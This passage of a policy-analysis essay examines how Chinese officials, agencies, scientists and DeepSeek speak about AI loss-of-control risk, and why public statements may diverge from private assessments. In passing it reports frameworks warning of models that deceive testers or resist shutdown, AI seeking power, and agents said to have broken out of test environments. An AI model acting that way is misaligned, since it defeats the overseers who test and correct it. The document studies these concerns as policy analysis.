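- **Qing Yuan's sentence** opens with "more alarming still". This is a real comparison, and it puts the threat to human survival above deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure and military accidents. But Chinese writers, like English ones, often use such a phrase to introduce the last item on a list. The comparison also covers only the dangers in one paragraph, and political security is not among them.

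The table sets out the main texts in order of date.

| Text | Rank | Risk named | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Standards committee under the internet regulator | Future AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control | Secure development, evaluation and monitoring |
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | Vice premier, Politburo Standing Committee | A "gray rhino" caused by reckless competition between countries | Rules negotiated through the United Nations |
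| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | General secretary, in an official summary | "Unprecedented" risks, with no scenario | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Standards committee under the internet regulator | A sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI seeks power | Consensus on tackling loss of control together |
| Yang Jianlei in Hongqi Wengao, June 2026 | Professor, in a Party journal | Unfounded fear of AI, and blind faith in it | Domestic technology and industrial use, with monitoring |
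| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | General secretary, full text | Loss of control; "inherent and secondary risks" | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Wang Lihong's press conference, September 2026 | Deputy bureau head at the internet regulator | "Extreme loss-of-control risk", second of five | None in the published summary |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | Minister of state security, signed | Six risks, starting with political security; no heading on loss of control | Security reviews, a monitoring platform and AI laws |
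| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Standards committee under the internet regulator | Recursive self-improvement; models that deceive testers or resist shutdown | Shared norms on catastrophic risks; human control at all times |
| Qing Yuan in Qiushi, November 2026 | Probable pen name, in the Party's leading journal | Misaligned goals in an intelligence explosion; a threat to human survival | Unspecified red lines; cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects |

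## Why a public statement may differ from the assessment behind it

Officials write public statements on AI risk for several audiences at once, and seldom mainly to tell the world what they believe. A minister may privately think that loss of control is far more likely than the published line implies, or that the danger is overblown. Either way, before saying so he has to consider how Washington, investors, his own subordinates and rival ministries would react.

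| Audience | If he sounds less worried than he is | If he sounds more worried than he is |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | He gives no support to calls for a slowdown, but weakens any later request for cooperation | He looks responsible and may encourage rivals to be cautious, but invites demands that China restrain its own laboratories |
| Developing countries | Chinese AI is easier to offer as aid or sell | He has a better case for rules that give them a vote, but they may become wary of Chinese models |
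| Lower officials | They keep adopting AI, perhaps carelessly | They take precautions, or stop adopting it |
| Investors | They keep their money in Chinese AI companies | They expect new restrictions and may sell |
| The public | People stay calm, but will blame him if something goes wrong | People accept tighter controls, or ask why the state is promoting the technology |
| Rival agencies | He avoids a fight with those that promote industry | He strengthens his own claim to money and authority |

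A Chinese official speaking in public can't easily send each audience a different message. A warning strong enough to impress the United Nations would also reach a provincial official who is deciding whether to buy AI software.

### Reasons to sound calmer

The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026). Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological competition. A minister who announced that agents might escape human control would give local officials a reason to miss these targets. But the pressure to avoid such statements evidently has limits, because during the campaign TC260 published its warning about models that deceive testers and resist shutdown.

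Fear of public panic explains less of the gap between public statements and private assessments than one might expect. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, the website of a Party newspaper, published a report headed "Doomsday Warning" about three researchers at the American company Anthropic who thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The English translation is in Cowhig (2026), *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Censors worried about panic could have removed the report. They may object less to such a warning from Americans, since the same warning from a Chinese leader would raise the question of why his government is promoting AI so hard.

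Publicly agreeing with a foreign warning also carries a diplomatic risk. An official who accepts an American's account of the danger may seem to accept the American's remedy too, which may include keeping advanced chips out of China.

Calling Chinese models dangerous would frighten customers, but calling them too weak to be dangerous would admit that China is behind. Speaking only about "AI" in general avoids both problems, and companies can also avoid them by keeping quiet. Lee notes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, reportedly tests its models for dangerous capabilities but doesn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests found anything alarming.

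Secrecy hides an assessment without making the public version more or less alarming. A serious study of loss of control would describe what Chinese models can do, which tests they fail and which networks an escaped system could reach. Any government would classify those details, even if the conclusions didn't worry it.

For an individual official, the safest level of worry to express is usually the one the leadership has already expressed. If he goes further, he contradicts the official line, and if nothing happens he has also been wrong. Even if he turns out to be right, the superiors who ignored him may not reward him. Xi spoke publicly of loss of control in July 2026, and the regulator's remark about "extreme loss-of-control risk", the third version of the framework and the Qiushi article all came later. Officials may have become more worried, especially after OpenAI's agents broke out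 of their test environment in July. But Xi had also made it safer to talk about loss of control, so people who had worried for years may have been saying so openly for the first time.

### Reasons to sound more alarmed

Expressing worry about AI in public can be good diplomacy. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said during his September visit to Washington that the technology must develop under human control. The Manila Times' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described Xi's tone as the more measured of the two. The remark had almost no downside for Xi and made him look like the responsible partner.

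Officials can also use a danger that crosses borders to argue for international rules. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set the standards. An official could argue that if AI might escape human control, a handful of American companies should not decide by themselves how much testing is enough. Developing countries, which hold most of the votes at the United Nations, would then have grounds to demand a say too. The official could make this argument because he fears the danger or because he wants China to have an equal role in setting the rules.

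Within China, officials can voice alarm about AI for reasons that have little to do with long-term risk. Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind when he calls for keeping AI "under human control." Such a call can justify both tests for models that resist shutdown and closer monitoring of what people post.

Agencies also want money and authority. The national monitoring platform and stronger security reviews that Chen Yixin requested would probably give his ministry more to do, whatever he believes about AI. The Cyberspace Administration would benefit if leaders thought models were hard to control. But each agency has an interest in exaggerating a different danger. An intelligence chief gains most from fear of hostile foreigners. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. An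 official can therefore exaggerate the threat from AI in general and still make long-term risk look smaller than he thinks it is.

### Perhaps there is no single assessment

The explanations so far apply only if Chinese leaders hold a view on long-term AI risk and adjust it for publication. The leaders may not hold such a view, and official texts may differ only because the agencies that write them differ.

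Lee sorts the main agencies into two camps. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration are mostly concerned with control. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, favour speed because they have to deliver the adoption targets. A smaller community worries about what the most advanced models might do. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Lee thinks this community has far less institutional authority than either camp.

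Lee concludes from this that the two countries are having different arguments. Americans argue about how to weigh safety against speed, meaning how fast models should become more capable when nobody can fully test them. In China the argument is about speed and control, where "control" means the Party's command over information, data and social order, and "speed" includes how quickly people and businesses adopt AI as well as how quickly the models improve. On this reading, Chen wasn't avoiding rogue AI when he began with political security.

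Lee's reading fits Chen's essay better than it fits the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration, which Lee puts in the control camp, supervises the committee that warned of recursive self-improvement. Lee acknowledges that the camps blur in practice. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, sees less contrast between the countries. He told AFP, in *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), that their safety concerns have more similarities than differences. Lee also has to infer the Party's priorities from published texts. Doctrine requires officials to put political security first, so political security may be less dominant in private discussion than in those texts.

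If the agencies simply disagree, each text could honestly state its agency's view, with no hidden assessment behind it. Each agency should then keep naming the same dangers year after year. The security ministry has roughly done that, since its lists of 2023 and 2026 are much alike. If the leadership has a settled view and is managing how it appears in public, the texts should change together when the leadership changes its message. There is some sign of this too, because Xi's sentence about human control soon appeared in the framework and in Qiushi. But agencies that disagree about the danger can still copy the same sentence.

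### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses little by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act or commitment that would leave someone who didn't mean it much worse off. Most official Chinese remarks about losing control of AI are cheap talk, but they can still carry information.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much a speaker with a stake in the listener's decision can convey with words alone. To apply their model to an invented case, suppose Beijing privately rates the danger of AI at some figure between 0 and 100, and Washington at first considers every figure equally likely. Washington wants its level of caution to match the true figure, but Beijing wants Washington to be 10 points more cautious than that, perhaps because this would slow American laboratories.

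Beijing can't credibly announce an exact number, because Washington knows it would be tempted to add 10 points. But it can credibly choose between two vague words, calling the danger "serious" if its private figure is above 30 and "manageable" if the figure is below 30. When Washington hears "serious", it assumes 65, the middle of the range from 30 to 100. When it hears "manageable", it assumes 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30. Beijing wants Washington to act on a figure 10 points above its own. If its own figure is exactly 30, it wants Washington to act on 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Above 30 it does better with "serious", and below 30 with "manageable", so it has no reason to lie about which side of 30 its figure is on.

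A speaker may thus have to be vague to be believed at all, so phrases such as "cannot rule out" aren't necessarily evasive. A word that goes against the speaker's interest is also more informative. In the example, Beijing wants to overstate the risk, so "manageable" narrows its figure to a range of 30 points, while "serious" leaves a range of 70. If Beijing wanted Washington to be 25 or more points too cautious, neither word would be credible. Foreigners reading real Chinese texts have a harder problem than Washington does in the example, because they don't know whether the speaker wants to overstate or understate the risk.

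Having a second audience can discourage a speaker from lying. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a claim neither of two listeners would believe in private can be credible when the speaker makes it to both at once, because a lie that helps with one may do harm with the other. If Xi exaggerated the danger to impress the United Nations, provincial officials might slow their adoption of AI. If he played it down to encourage them, he would weaken his case for a say in global rules. But this works only if both audiences understand the words in the same way, and "human control" is vague enough for them to interpret it differently.

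In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the American company OpenAI, agreed with calls for a slower pace and announced that his company was suspending its stock market flotation, according to *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), in the French journal Le Grand Continent. Delaying the flotation is better evidence of worry than a message of agreement, because it puts money at stake. But companies postpone flotations for many reasons, including weak markets, and an expensive act is good evidence of a belief only when other motives are unlikely.

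Beijing could show credibly that it is worried by holding back a Chinese model that had failed a safety test, publishing the failure, or letting foreign inspectors watch the tests. Heavy spending on monitoring would be weaker evidence, since the same equipment could be used for censorship. The 70% and 90% adoption targets are evidence against such worry, because officials will have to answer for them, and a leadership that expected agents to escape control within a few years would have had a reason not to set them. But it set them in 2025, before the incidents of the following summer.

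### The argument over slowing down, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the company and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates the American uproar from this resignation. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay arguing for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said they agreed.

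Amodei warned that, unless researchers slowed down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months, and he wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", and he called on Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

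The Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed the essay in an editorial the next day, and Lee quotes state media as calling the slowdown proposal a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin's essay appeared the same day, Sunday 13 September. Despite the timing, it probably wasn't a reply, because a minister would normally need more than a day to write such an essay and get it approved.

When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about Amodei on Monday, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. He didn't claim that AI was safe or that Amodei's forecast was wrong. His complaint about vicious competition even resembles Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos that the danger came from reckless competition.

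Xinhua, the state news agency, gave its readers a limited idea of what Guo was answering. Its story, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), presents Amodei's call as a response to fears of "misuse" and mentions neither the swarm of agents nor the chip restrictions. The English-language Global Times was franker about the risks in an article published just before midnight, Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). The experts in that article rejected the American idea of a race, partly on the grounds that even the winner could not escape AI's dangers.

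A week later the two governments discussed AI during trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the meeting Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. The leaders finished without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But their governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

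### Two accounts of one agreement

The American and Chinese announcements match almost word for word, so diplomats probably negotiated the text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The bulletin in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the ordinary term.

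Specialists use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because he dislikes the usual name. Someone who read only the American announcement could think that Xi had agreed to talks about superhuman machines. Beijing may have kept "AI" because all its other documents use it, or because it didn't want to seem to endorse a larger claim. Neither reason would show how likely Chinese officials think superhuman machines are.

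Both governments left the agreement vague. The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). ABC News described the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement as "light on details" (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, has given the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and he described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (Reuters, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI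 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent took part in the negotiations and has a reason to make the results sound substantial, while other American officials had a reason to make them sound modest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Beijing has been asking for something close to such governance. Foreigners who learn about China's commitments from Washington therefore need to allow for American motives as well as Chinese ones.

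Beijing gave up little by agreeing to the channel. It could have to give up more the first time a Chinese laboratory has a serious accident and officials have to decide whether to tell Washington.

### Which explanations fit the sequence

Reluctance to endorse a foreign call for restraint is the motive that fits best. Guo attacked the American appeal without disputing the danger, and within two weeks Beijing had accepted talks in which the two governments were equals. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). But outsiders can infer little from this motive about how worried Beijing is, because a government would have rejected an appeal that came with chip restrictions whether it privately shared Amodei's fears or found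 them absurd.

A desire to protect growth would also lead Beijing to refuse a slowdown. But if that were the main motive, officials would probably keep quiet about the dangers. In the first half of September, both the internet regulator and the security minister published lists of them.

If Beijing was exaggerating the danger to gain influence, it missed an obvious opportunity. Three of the best-known AI executives in the United States had just agreed that their industry was moving too fast. Guo could have agreed with them, blamed American companies and proposed the United Nations as the solution. Instead, he called their warning fearmongering. Xi did stress human control in Washington ten days later, next to a president who dismissed the danger, so diplomatic standing may have mattered more there.

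Public statements differ by agency. Within two weeks, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator listed extreme loss of control among the risks, Chen wrote mostly about foreign adversaries, and Guo defended China's place in global governance. Each was addressing the subject his or her job covers. Yet none denied that AI could escape human control, and none supported slowing down. Plausibly, the leadership has ruled out slowing down but hasn't agreed on how large the danger is. The same statements would also fit a leadership that has privately agreed on an estimate and left each agency to cover its own part of the subject.

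Officials may also have sounded calm because they weren't very worried. Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. An official who trusted this plan could take loss of control seriously as a technical problem and still find talk of extinction far-fetched. But the Chinese police could not reach a system that had copied itself onto foreign servers.

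### What is different about China

Western governments hold back assessments too. Britain publishes a National Risk Register but classifies the fuller assessment behind it. American intelligence chiefs testify to Congress in public, then continue in closed session. Trump also has reasons to sound calm about AI, having said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Coxon accused executives and senior researchers at American companies of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press, and wrote that he hears the same people express fear.

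In the United States, though, someone who knows about such a gap can expose it. Coxon's first post had 172 million views by the time Mok reproduced it. American reporters could then question the companies, and opposition politicians could question the government. China has no opposition party or independent national press, and a post like Coxon's could spread there only if censors left it up. They blocked Hu Wei's essay on Ukraine within hours.

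Le Grand Continent observed that Chinese technology bosses, like the country's leaders, stayed discreet while their American counterparts were calling for a slowdown. They may not have been alarmed, but they also had little to gain by speaking. According to Lee, Chinese developers usually have a more immediate worry than any future capability of their models: a regulatory violation, especially over politically sensitive content, could jeopardise their business.

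## What scientists, advisers and company founders reveal about official thinking

Chinese scientists have spoken much more openly than company bosses. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, and no known official text is as blunt. Several scientists who talk like this have ties to the government, so foreigners often treat them as a guide to what leaders think, though how reliable they are as a guide depends on why they can speak so freely.

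### How far an expert can go

A professor can speak more freely about long-term AI risk than a minister, whose words commit the state. If the professor turns out to be wrong about superintelligence, no ministry has to change its plans. The leadership also doesn't seem to have settled its position on long-term risk yet, which leaves experts plenty of room to discuss it.

The leadership has a settled policy on AI in general, which is that development and safety go together, and experts usually write within it. In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University says that experts close to the state usually explain a new technology, weigh its gains and risks, and then prescribe how the authorities can steer it towards existing goals. An expert can apparently say that AI might kill everyone, as long as the proposed remedy is better government. Saying that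 the Party can't be trusted with AI would presumably be much riskier.

Experts also have their own motives. Logogram suspects that some speak about AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted technologists, especially those who took up the subject recently and say little of substance. Others may be repeating a message that officials asked them to promote. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that humans had already lost control of machines that still had only rudimentary intelligence. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. He may still be right, and he was making similar points before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable.

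### Four experts and their access to officials

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, may have closer ties to the government than any other expert who warns about advanced AI. He advises the State Council, and he chaired the science ministry's expert committee that published the 2021 norms on keeping AI under human control. In 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

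On 19 August 2026 Xue discussed the same danger in a Chinese television interview, summarised in Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026) ("AI is racing ahead: how do we hit the brakes?"). Xue contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, whose consequences people fully understand, and the summary singles out recursive self-improvement as especially alarming. He suggested red lines in the form of technical standards, similar to the international rules on nuclear non-proliferation. He also wanted governments and companies to stop behaving like cat and mouse, and pointed out that rival chipmakers such as Samsung and Intel had shared basic research in the 1990s. His red lines are a little more concrete than those in the Qiushi article three months later, but he didn't say which AI abilities would cross them.

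Yicai's editors introduce the interview with Xue by saying that AI evolving beyond human understanding is a real possibility and not science fiction. This is the most dramatic statement on the page, and a foreigner looking for quotations could easily attribute it to Xue by mistake. It is still interesting, because Yicai is state-owned.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the committee that Xue chaired. He also runs a Beijing institute that appears to carry out safety tests on Chinese models. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short or long term. That year he also signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

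On 9 January 2026 the People's Daily published a conversation between Zeng and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. English excerpts appeared a month later in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng expects superintelligence to surpass humans in every respect and develop its own consciousness. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic, he argues, because such a capable system would magnify the error. Developers now instil values largely by having people rate a model's answers, and he thinks this will probably fail with superintelligence. He would rather have AI develop moral intuition and altruism by itself, though he doesn't explain how anyone would check that it had. He concludes that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety.

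Eight months later, when Americans appealed for a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering. Chinese state media had already published an argument for going slower, but it came from a Chinese scientist who praised Beijing's own governance initiative. This supports the view that officials objected in September mainly to who was asking and on what terms.

The conversation doesn't make slowing down official policy. A discussion with a named commentator carries less weight than a People's Daily editorial, and China Daily added a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own. In June, the Party press also printed Yang Jianlei's dismissal of panic about AI, so it seems willing to publish both views.

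Yao's influence rests more on prestige. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. Singer and colleagues mention no government committee in their profile of him. He has also helped convene meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issued joint warnings about AI. According to MIRI, he said in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

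Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. By 2015 he was already writing about machines that might surpass the human brain, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But in 2025 he said the right response to danger was to speed up defences, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a sharp spear. Logogram notes that his laboratory has produced little safety research. Huang has long expected human-level AI around 2045, whereas the official texts give no date.

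Leaders who wanted advice on long-term risk could have asked any of these four, or read their views in internal reports. They can also listen to scientists in person, as the standing committee of the national legislature did in 2018, when Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision, gave it a lecture on AI (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). But the advice would differ. Zeng would slow down a little, Xue would set technical limits, and Huang would put more money into defences while the technology advanced.

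### Influence, permission or display

Zeng's appearance in the People's Daily has three possible explanations. He may be changing officials' minds, in which case outsiders could use his statements to predict policy. The authorities may let him speak because they find his view acceptable, which shows only that they haven't ruled it out. Or they may be putting him forward to reassure foreigners, in which case his statements show what Beijing wants foreigners to believe.

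The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association is a good test, because outsiders know much more about it than about most such decisions. Singer and colleagues reconstructed it from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese texts. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. In June 2024, at a conference held by Huang's laboratory, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In July the Central Committee called for an AI oversight system, and over the following months groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete to become the national institute. Some websites claimed to represent it already. In September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research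 Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name the Association used when it appeared in Paris in February 2025.

The order of events suggests the experts had some influence. They were asking for an institute before the Central Committee said anything about oversight, and they eventually got one under a name Zeng had already used. But Party decisions take months to draft, so well-connected experts may have known what was coming.

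The open competition suggests that officials permitted the Association more than they ordered it. If they had planned it from the start, they probably would not have let rival groups put up websites. They waited more than a year after Bletchley and then approved a network that most of the main groups could join, so no group had to lose the competition. One surprising member is an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, which has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development alongside the safety specialists.

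Plenty of evidence also suggests that the Association is meant for display. It made its debut abroad, and when Singer and colleagues studied it, it had a website only in English and no apparent staff, budget or programme for testing Chinese models. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Its main public champion was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, though its website doesn't mention her. She announced it in an article in an English-language newspaper, where she also defended open-source models, in which China is strong, against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that they could be dangerous.

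A wish to impress foreigners explains the Association's form better than it explains the scientists' warnings. Many of those warnings are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or in speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. Logogram points out that this would be an ineffective way to deceive foreigners. Most likely, worried scientists pushed for an institute, and the government approved a version that would be useful abroad and have few drawbacks at home. Singer and colleagues similarly think that the experts are genuinely concerned and that official backing came mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

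If the experts have influence at home, it should eventually be visible in official spending, not just on a website. Singer and colleagues proposed in June 2025 to watch whether leaders engaged seriously with the dangers of advanced AI and made concrete commitments. Xi has since spoken publicly about loss of control, but without making such commitments. So far the experts' ideas have appeared more in official language than in official spending.

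### How foreigners choose their quotations

Many foreign claims about Chinese concern rest on collections of quotations in which the same few people keep appearing. Zeng, for example, is in three of the eleven entries in the April 2026 version of MIRI's memo. MIRI was looking for signs of cooperation, so it had no reason to quote officials who showed no interest.

Most of the entries also come from texts or events with a foreign or international audience, such as Davos, the Security Council and the Association's English website. If Beijing does put some speakers forward for foreigners, it would do so there. One entry is The Economist's judgement, rather than a Chinese statement, that Xi "takes the doomers' concerns seriously". That judgement is based on the 2024 plenum clause, whose drafters may have had other dangers in mind. The memo also dates the Association's founding to June 2025, four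 months after its launch. Singer and colleagues published their study that June, which may explain the mistake.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, were more open about their method. They searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks, and used the results to find further terms, including "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured officials and senior academics, and looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They warned that their search wasn't systematic and that they hadn't tried to describe the debate over how likely the risks were.

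Three of their seven Chinese quotations on safety come from TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, and two of those three concern illegal or politically forbidden content. The most frightening quotation, that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe, apparently comes from a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote. Logogram calls that paper meandering and sometimes confused.

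The two collections also share a source, a website of translated expert views run by Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy. Wasil and Durgin cite it for four of the scientists they quote, and MIRI cites it for Zeng. The two collections are therefore not fully independent evidence of widespread concern.

Even a perfect search for alarming statements couldn't show how common concern is. Suppose China had 1,000 senior AI experts. The search might produce the same ten quotations whether 500 of them were seriously worried or only 20. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to start with a list of experts and record what each had said about the danger, including those who dismissed it or never mentioned it. Wasil and Durgin may well be right to call the scholars worried about existential risk an "influential minority", but their method couldn't have established that.

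### What students at two universities thought

A survey can measure how many people aren't worried about AI risk. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students, about half of them at Peking University and half at Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. Many of the country's future officials and AI researchers will have studied at one of them.

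| Statement | Agreed | Neutral or unsure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Developers worldwide should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |

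On another question, 60.7% of the students thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while about 26% expected it to be safe regardless. This shows broad support for the idea that cooperation matters, but we can't tell from it what the students would want China to give up for cooperation.

The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. They put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last in a similar poll. Asked which dangers of AI worried them most, 27% of the students chose surveillance, the most common answer, and existential risk came second. This is compatible with ranking AI last as a cause of extinction, because someone can think extinction is among the worst things AI might do and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause it. None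 of the four experts mentions surveillance in the statements above, which may be another sign of limits on what experts can say publicly.

The researchers recruited volunteers through online forums open only to students at each university and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. Students who cared about AI may have been more likely to answer, and some may have chosen safe answers. The 85% support for government regulation is hard to interpret without knowing how many of these students would support regulating almost anything. The survey is also more than two and a half years old, and AI agents have since broken out of test environments. An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI questioned students and scholars in AI-related fields, who are closer to being experts. In that survey, 76% thought AI at or above human level was possible, though most didn't expect it before 2050.

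### DeepSeek in private

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met investors online for four hours. In July a purported transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet. It offers a rare chance to compare a leading Chinese developer's private and public statements about advanced AI.

Momentum Works, which translated part of the transcript, warns that Liang hasn't confirmed it, and Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg hadn't verified it. But Fortune also reported that Liang suspended a new round of fundraising partly because he was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. The South China Morning Post had described the meeting in June, before the leak, and its source said Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. The transcript is therefore probably genuine in outline, though some of the wording may be wrong.

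According to the translation, Liang said that DeepSeek's next model should above all be useful to DeepSeek, so it could help build the version after it. He called this the fastest route to AGI. He said AI still needed people to work alongside it, but progress might become non-linear as AI sped up AI research. This is close to the recursive self-improvement that Xue warned about in August and TC260 in September, though Liang seems to have described it as a business plan.

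The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours with investors, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. This is weaker evidence of indifference than it sounds, because the investors wanted to know about chips, costs and profits. None of the thirteen questions that Momentum Works translated is about safety. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank in Washington, offers another possible reason in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*. He says Chinese laboratories expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security, so they may regard the hardest safety problems as somebody else's job.

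Liang's private and public statements about DeepSeek's goal match. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) reports that he had already told a Chinese technology publication in two interviews that the company's ultimate aim was AGI. Officials apparently saw no need to hide his ambitions, since The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Yicai covered the transcript.

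DeepSeek had been gloomier in public about AI's dangers. In November 2025 Liang stayed away from a conference in Wuzhen and sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). Chen said that within 10 to 20 years AI could take over the rest of the work people do, and that technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender". *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* reports that he was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. His warning was about jobs, not about AI escaping control. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, observes that it was still bold, because Beijing had spent years trying to bury the subject.

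Liang was franker in private about computer chips. According to ChinaTalk, he told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That remark could cause trouble with Washington, and perhaps with Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips. So the leak does show a company withholding information from the public, but that information had little to do with long-term risk.

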